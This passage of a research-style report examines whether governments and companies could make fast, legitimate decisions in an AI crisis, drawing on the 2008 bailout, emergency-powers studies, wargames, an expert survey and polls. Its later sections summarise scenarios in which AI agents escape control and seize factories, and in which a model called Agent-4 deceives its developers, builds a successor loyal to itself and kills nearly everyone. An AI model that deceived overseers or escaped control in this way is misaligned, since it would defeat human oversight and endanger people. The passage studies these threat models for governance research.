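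On 20 September, Paulson's department sent Congress a three-page proposal for the rescue fund. The proposal would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. Negotiators dropped that protection, divided the money into instalments and added an inspector general and an oversight panel. The House still rejected the bill on 29 September, by 228 votes to 205, and the main American share index fell 7% that day. On 1 October the Senate passed a version with more deposit insurance and some tax breaks. Two days later the House accepted it by 263 to 171, and Bush signed it.

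Congress passed an enormous and unpopular law 13 days after receiving the request, which is good evidence that legislatures aren't always too slow. But its members had watched share prices collapse after their first vote. An AI developer's decision to let a model build its successor might produce no such warning, or the developer's share price might rise.

The law's broad wording also let officials change the plan. Paulson had asked for money to buy bad assets from banks, then used much of it to buy shares in the banks. On 13 October he called nine bank leaders to the Treasury and pressed them all to accept the investment.

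Congress took some of the power back in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The law ended emergency loans to rescue single firms, such as those for Bear Stearns and AIG (Federal Reserve, 2015). It allowed only programmes open to a broad group of borrowers and approved by the Treasury Secretary. Jeb Hensarling, a former chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, thought this had failed to rein in the central bank. Janet Yellen, Bernanke's successor, warned that tighter limits would essentially end the Federal Reserve's remaining ability to act in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* records both views.

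Events since then support a middle position. In 2020 the Federal Reserve used the narrower power for large lending programmes during the pandemic, so the limits had not stopped it from acting in an emergency. The Congressional Budget Office eventually put the cost of the 2008 rescue fund at $31.1 billion, far less than the $443.5 billion the Treasury paid out. Neither figure includes the cost of the recession, which regulators had failed to prevent.

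### Do governments hand emergency powers back?

A single case of Congress taking powers back could be an exception. The economist Robert Higgs argued in the 1980s that governments expand during crises and never fully shrink afterwards. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* links this ratchet effect to long emergencies such as Egypt's, which lasted from 1981 to 2012. These examples show that governments can hold on to emergency powers, but not how often they do.

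At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019, according to the *Introduction* to Bjørnskov and Voigt's book on emergencies (2024). In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) studied 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries very rapidly regained their previous civil liberties and quality of institutions. The return took longer where the constitution gave the executive more additional power, and in some countries it may never have happened in practice.

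Governments also break the rules during emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Mahdi Khesali) classifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about one in seven, as unlawful because the government ignored the procedure for making the declaration, exceeded the powers it allowed or kept it going past the legal limit. Autocracies were more likely to do this than democracies, but *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) reports that the pattern reversed during the pandemic. Democratic institutions may therefore protect less well when a threat is new and nearly everyone is frightened, as people might be after a serious AI incident.

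In a more worrying study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This does not show that emergencies cause the erosion, since leaders who want more power may declare them as an excuse. In an earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) estimated 59% and called emergencies a possible symptom of a democracy already in trouble. The change in the estimate is a reason not to rely on the exact number.

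The best short-term data come from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that measures democracy. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) tracked whether 144 countries violated democratic standards in their response to Covid, for example by harassing journalists, sidelining the legislature or setting no end date for emergency measures.

| Violations | April–June 2020 | October–December 2020 | April–June 2021 |
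|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 countries | 28 | 34 |
| Minor | 31 | 52 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 44 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 20 | 19 |

The number of major violators almost halved within six months, then hardly changed. Many governments corrected themselves quickly but a smaller group did not, which fits neither a universal ratchet nor a general return to normal. The data end in June 2021. They also count abuses rather than powers, so a government could score well while keeping an unused power for later.

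Courts account for some of the best recoveries, but a ruling constrains a leader only if the people who carry out his orders obey the court. Lesotho's prime minister suspended parliament in March 2020, and the High Court ruled the suspension illegal the next month. Parliament met again, and the country's score improved from 0.4 to 0.1 on a scale where 1 is worst. In El Salvador, judges ruled against President Nayib Bukele three times over arbitrary detentions. He defied them, and in May 2021 he orchestrated a purge of the judges involved.

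*Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule. Checks on governments also had a drawback. In some democracies, courts forced governments to drop quarantine or testing rules that were useful against the virus, according to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*. Judges could make the same mistake by blocking a justified order to stop an AI model.

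In the United States, 25 states still had Covid emergency orders in February 2022, almost two years into the pandemic. They included 12 of the 14 states fully controlled by Democrats and eight of the 23 fully controlled by Republicans, according to Ballotpedia's *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states* (2022), so politics probably affected how long the emergency seemed to last. Many legislatures then cut their governors' powers. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) calls this a shortsighted overcorrection that would leave governors less able to handle the next crisis.

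National emergencies last longer. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated ones still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 (Little, History.com). Congress ended them with a 1976 law that also let it cancel future emergencies without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such vetoes by Congress were unconstitutional. Cancelling an emergency now takes two-thirds of both houses if the president objects (Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*).

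Presidents have since renewed some emergencies for decades. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) still lists one about Iran from November 1979 and one from the week of the September 2001 attacks. Most of the old ones support foreign sanctions, so they affect Americans less than their age suggests. Diamond points to a more direct danger in the Defense Production Act. Once a president has declared any national emergency, he can waive the act's usual limits on directing investment in American industry, and courts often decline to review the declaration.

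He also notes that the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026 because they went beyond the law Trump had cited. Courts can therefore enforce limits on emergency powers if Congress has written them into the statute. For AI, such a statute could let the executive stop a model but not take it over.

### The cases compared

| Case | Time available | Number of actors | Formal decider | Actual decider | Recovery |
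|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Decades | Hundreds of companies | Parliament; Congress and the states | Mostly company managers and investors | Strong safety law in Britain after 49 years; effective rate control in the US after 19 |
| July 1914 | 12 days from ultimatum to general war | Five great powers and Serbia | Monarchs and cabinets | A few dozen ministers, monarchs and generals | Four years of war; later rules for delay failed |
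| Atomic bomb, 1945 | 67 days from the May meeting to Hiroshima | One government with the bomb | The president | Groves, Stimson and Marshall | Presidential control after two bombings; electronic locks ordered 17 years later |
| Gene splicing, 1974–76 | Two years | A small number of laboratories | Laboratories and their funders | Berg's group, the Asilomar meeting, then the NIH | Funders relaxed the rules when no harm appeared |
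| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Months, in secret | One researcher and a few helpers | Chinese health authorities | He Jiankui | Prison and a criminal law; the births were irreversible |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Weekends; 13 days for Congress | A few officials and about a dozen large firms | Federal Reserve, Treasury and Congress | Mainly Paulson, Bernanke and a few colleagues | Congress narrowed the powers in 2010 |

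Decision-makers were under similar time pressure in July 1914 and September 2008, so speed alone does not explain the different results. In 2008 one government had legal authority over most of the firms and enough money to rescue them, while nobody in 1914 had authority over all the great powers. An emergency among American AI developers could resemble 2008 if Congress passed a suitable law in advance. An emergency between the United States and China would be closer to 1914, because nobody has authority over both countries.

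These comparisons are suggestive at best, because there are more plausible explanations than cases. The outcomes might depend on speed, the number of actors, the money involved, the law or the quality of a few leaders. Even a random sample of five cases, with institutions coping in three, would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true success rate.

These four cases are not a random sample. Anyone who selects historical cases knows how they ended, and a different selection could support a different conclusion. An optimist might choose Frances Kelsey, the American official who refused to approve the drug thalidomide in the early 1960s, and the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. A pessimist might choose leaded petrol, which companies sold for decades after doctors first warned about it. Successful precautions are also easy to miss, because few people write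 books about accidents that did not happen.

The participants shaped much of the record. Stimson defended the use of the atomic bomb in print, and Paulson and Bernanke both published memoirs of the financial crisis. After the First World War, the German foreign ministry ran an office to dispute Germany's responsibility for the war and supported publications that took its side. Historians can correct for some of this by comparing documents, but the worst possible failures would have left no historians, so they are missing from the record however likely they were.

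## Role-play exercises, scenarios and surveys

No historical case includes a company about to switch on an AI that could outperform everyone who might restrain it, so researchers can put people in that situation only through role-play. Since 2020 they have run many exercises in which players act as chief executives, presidents and security advisers.

### The Intelligence Rising games

The fullest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford developed to teach people about AI risk. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to 12 players. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the others play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

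Each turn covers about two years. Each team chooses two policy actions of any kind, from subsidizing chip factories to blockading Taiwan. It also decides how to divide its research effort, including how much to devote to safety. Teams may keep their choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, rolling dice where the result is uncertain. If a team deploys "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, another roll helps determine whether the AI is safe.

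Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe frequencies in words.

| Event | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| Companies race one another when research is public | Almost always |
| The two states compete directly, usually after taking over companies | A large minority of games |
| China seizes Taiwan's chip factories by force | About a third of the most recent games |
| Teams agree to slow down or develop the AI jointly | A few games, and usually at least one team cheats |
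| Someone uses nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team delays deploying the final AI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

The last result is the most striking because the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team a delay in almost every game. Many players also knew the risks well. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

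The roughly 40 teams were far from a random sample of real decision-makers. If they had been one, their record of no delays would suggest that fewer than about 7% of such people would wait. But players face no real consequences for gambling with humanity's future, and after hours of trying to win, some may want to see what happens. Some teams did pause earlier in the game, before anyone had the most advanced AI, and the facilitators found that this often prevented a catastrophe. The games therefore suggest that a pause is easier to get at that earlier stage. The real pauses of 2026 fit that pattern, since no company yet had an AI that could win the race outright.

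Players in charge of China and a Chinese company tended to act as a single team, and the state could take over the company fairly easily. American governments had more trouble taking control of companies. A facilitator might require an extra dice roll to represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit by the company. The government often settled for a partnership in which the armed forces protected the company, but the company kept the final decision on deployment and so had effective authority over the AI.

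### How the rules shape the results

Some of these results follow from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so their finding that governments were slow and reactive partly reflects the rules. The extra dice roll for an American takeover also shapes the results, although it rests on a reasonable guess about Congress and the courts.

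The three facilitators who wrote up the lessons also designed and ran the game, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge both limits. They report that players usually had China act more consistently on safety than the United States. Most games took place in Britain or the United States, so this may reflect how Western players imagine Chinese leaders more than how those leaders would act.

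The players were also unrepresentative of society. Groups mostly heard of the game by word of mouth, and five games took place at conferences for effective altruism, a community in which many people work on AI risk. Such players might be unusually cautious, which would make their failure to delay more worrying. They might also have read so much about an AI race that they expected one and played accordingly.

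### Advising an absent president

RAND, an American policy research organization, runs shorter exercises about near-future crises. In a typical one, 10 to 16 people play the president's senior security advisers for two hours. They hear a briefing, debate the options and recommend what the president should do. The crisis then changes, and they debate again.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach human-level AI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it first and asks the government for direct support. The players had to judge whether to believe either claim. Those who thought that the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would have cut short the government's normal procedures.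 Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

So the players' beliefs about the prize affected how willing they were to bypass the usual checks. This matches the race models, but it also raises the possibility, which the models leave out, that a government might weaken its own procedures because of a company's claim that officials can't quickly verify.

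RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control launched the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a companion *Infinite Potential* report, describe four runs. In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed:

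- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks.

The government could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week about who was behind the attack might rule out the right response in the second. Players wanted a way to trace such attacks quickly, but many pointed out that AI companies employ most of the people who could do so. In a real crisis, the president's advisers might therefore depend on the company whose model had escaped.

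RAND's players were closer to government decision-making than those in most other exercises. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One of the four groups had no senior official and only one government staff member, so its discussion is weaker evidence of how a White House would behave.

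Nobody played the president in either scenario, so the exercises can show what advice a president might hear and how divided it might be, but not whether he would take it. His response to the advice may matter most, as in the account of Truman and the atomic bomb.

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, far more than these reports cover. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a biological scenario, again recommends preparing in advance, with better early warning of outbreaks and closer monitoring of the spread of dangerous AI. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which draws partly on five exercises, argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, and that businesses and civil society could make up for some of what governments fail to do.

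### When someone plays the AI

The AI Futures Project, whose race scenario Gan used, has one player act as the AI. That player draws the AI's goals at random, and these may match its developers' goals, be quite different, or be a mixture. The other players do not know which.

One person who played two versions reported that the humans easily won the first and the AIs easily won the second. In the first, the American president was much more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected a real one to be, and he led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. In the second, China was the worried and competent country, while the American government and companies behaved as expected. The AIs won that version apparently because China had much less influence over the leading developers.

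These were single games, so luck may explain much of the difference. Still, they raise the question of which government has to want a treaty. A careful government with no leading developers on its territory may be able to do little except threaten the one that has them.

| Exercise | Published record | Who made the last decision |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 games | Often the American company; in China, the state and company together; dice helped settle whether the AI was safe |
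| Two Moonshots | 6 runs | The president, whom nobody played |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs | The president, whom nobody played |
| AI Futures game with a careful United States | One player's account | The American government and its partners |
| AI Futures game with a careful China | One player's account | The AI systems |

### How ten people decide in "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project is better known for AI 2027, a detailed story that it published in April 2025. The group is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and it ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing the story. The leading American developer is a fictional company called OpenBrain. The decision reaches a small committee in four steps:

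1. Early in 2027, OpenBrain's AI learns to write code well enough to speed up the company's own research dramatically. China steals the model's weights, and the American government becomes more involved in the company.
2. By September, a model called Agent-4 does most of the research. Safety staff find signs that it is deceiving them, but no proof.
3. In October, someone leaks their memo to the press. The White House puts officials on an Oversight Committee alongside OpenBrain's leaders. It considers replacing the chief executive but gives up when employees protest.
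4. The committee has to decide whether the company may continue using Agent-4. China's best developer is about two months behind.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and this successor gains the committee's trust and eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes eight to two to restrict Agent-4 and investigate. It brings in outside researchers, who help confirm that Agent-4 is working against the company. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a safer model. The president uses emergency powers to give OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power so that the company stays ahead of China.

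Two people changing their minds would reverse the six-to-four vote. Congress, voters and other countries have no part in it. The vote to continue is still not a breakdown as defined here, because the responsible body's decision is carried out. The fault is that so few people make the decision, with a rival so close and so little time to find out whether their fears are correct.

The happier ending depends on a lot of luck. The lead has to be long enough to use some of it for safety work, and researchers have to solve in months a problem that many people expect to take years. The committee then controls the world's most powerful AI and has to refrain from using it to seize power. The story describes its technical assumptions as optimistic and does not recommend many of the choices its characters make.

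Both endings also assume that one company is clearly ahead. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, which is closer to the situation in late 2026. With competitors that close, a committee inside one company could gain very little time on its own.

In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland graded the story's predictions for 2025. Measurable AI progress had been roughly 65% as fast as in the story, while most of the less measurable predictions were about on schedule. The grades hardly test the story's predictions about politics and who will control AI, because it places nearly all its political events in 2026 and 2027. So far the government has intervened earlier than in the story, with its order against two Anthropic models in June 2026, but it has not joined the management of any developer.

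Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that the leading AI in the story gains enormous power while everyone else's defences barely improve. If other countries and companies also had AI that could detect new viruses and repair software, the world would depend less on one committee. He therefore distrusts plans that give control of the most capable AI to a few careful people. The objection is strong if AI improves gradually, but in a fast transition people might design better defences in time and still fail to build and install them.

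### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

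For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. An expert who put 15 points on "catastrophic" gave the risk a 15% chance of causing harm at that level. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming business as usual, with no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming practical, affordable precautions.

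| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With affordable precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | About 14% | At least 5% |

"Governance failure" here means that rules and oversight do not keep pace with AI, which is close to the outrun form of breakdown. The 14% is the estimated chance that this failure leads to a catastrophe by 2030, not the chance of the failure itself. An expert might think regulators will almost certainly fall behind but doubt that a catastrophe will result by then. The percentages also cannot be added up, because one disaster could involve several of these risks.

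The experts expected affordable precautions to reduce the danger from competition by more than half, but the danger from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. Concentrated power started higher and fell less, so the difference cannot be due to the effect Saeri and colleagues warn about, that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall. One expert's explanation was that the companies building AI are also the best placed to profit from it, so their advantage keeps growing. If the panel is right, rules that slow a race could leave the problem of unaccountable decision-makers largely unsolved.

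### How far the experts agreed

The experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. Their average estimate for competition was 16.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. Individual answers varied much more than this interval, which measures uncertainty about the average. Saeri and colleagues did not try to declare a consensus on these figures.

The consensus results cover only the experts' ratings of who is exposed to each risk and who is responsible for reducing it. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched the median exactly. By this test, the experts agreed for most risks that developers of general-purpose AI are highly or primarily responsible. They gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly high ratings. They rated users and the wider public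 as the most exposed, but at most moderately responsible.

This division of responsibility is normal for dangerous technologies. Airline passengers, for example, do not inspect aircraft. But Saeri and colleagues fear that developers and governments, the two groups with the most responsibility for AI, could fail together. Competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage, which gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

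The panel may have been more worried than experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and members rated only the risks they knew well, often ones they had chosen to study because they found them alarming. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse event, the deaths of about 800 million people. Few of the people who might make the decisions took part. Among members who named their type of employer, nine worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments.

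The panel also answered before the Hugging Face break-in, the Fable 5 order and the pauses of 2026. Governments and companies have since taken some precautions, so the world is now somewhere between the survey's two scenarios. Alexander Saeri, who led the survey, also ran the sessions in which the Intelligence Rising facilitators compared their lessons, so the two sources are not fully independent.

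### What the public would accept

The experts rated ordinary people as the most exposed, and ordinary people had no seat on the committee in "AI 2027". Pollsters have asked Americans what they want. The Pew Research Center and Gallup, both established polling organizations, each ran a poll, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, sponsored a third.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
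|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5,410 US adults, August 2024 | Will government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%; too far 21% |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it faster with fewer rules? | Keep the rules 80%; go faster 9% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Should anyone develop superhuman AI, and when? | Not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never: 64% |

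The table paraphrases the questions, but their exact wording matters. Gallup's question did not mention China, and some people might choose speed if they thought a rival would otherwise win. The Future of Life Institute's figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI after proof of safety. Nobody knows how to provide such proof, so both groups would in practice be supporting a long pause, though some may not have realized it.

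Americans who want stricter AI rules do not necessarily trust the government to apply them. In the Pew survey, 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI for safety. Companies began admitting embedded evaluators in 2026, which partly meets this demand, but the public would probably also expect the evaluators to be able to stop a dangerous model.

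An American decision would also affect people in other countries. In early 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, which has hardly any leading AI developers. Fewer trusted the United States (37%) or China (27%), where the leading developers are based.

All these polls came before the incidents of 2026, which may have strengthened support for regulation. They also measure what people prefer when a pollster asks, not how much they care. A senator may safely ignore a view that 80% of voters hold if almost none of them would change their vote over it.

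### A six-month halt

Suppose Congress considered a law barring companies for six months from using AI to build better AI. In the games, players who signed agreements near the end often cheated, which suggests passing the law early and setting up inspections first. The expert survey gives a reason to think the law would be worth the trouble, since its panel put the chance of catastrophe from competition well above what most industries would tolerate. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions work, so the survey cannot show whether a halt would be better than alternatives such as making developers pay for the harm they cause.

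The polls suggest that most Americans would accept the halt as legitimate, especially if independent experts checked that companies were obeying. Their acceptance would matter if a company publicly challenged the law or a president hesitated to enforce it, but less if the company could break the law in secret.

This evidence cannot be used to predict whether the halt would hold, because that would depend on a few executives and officials. A chief executive whose company has $70 billion of bills due within a year has reasons to continue that players in a two-hour game do not have.
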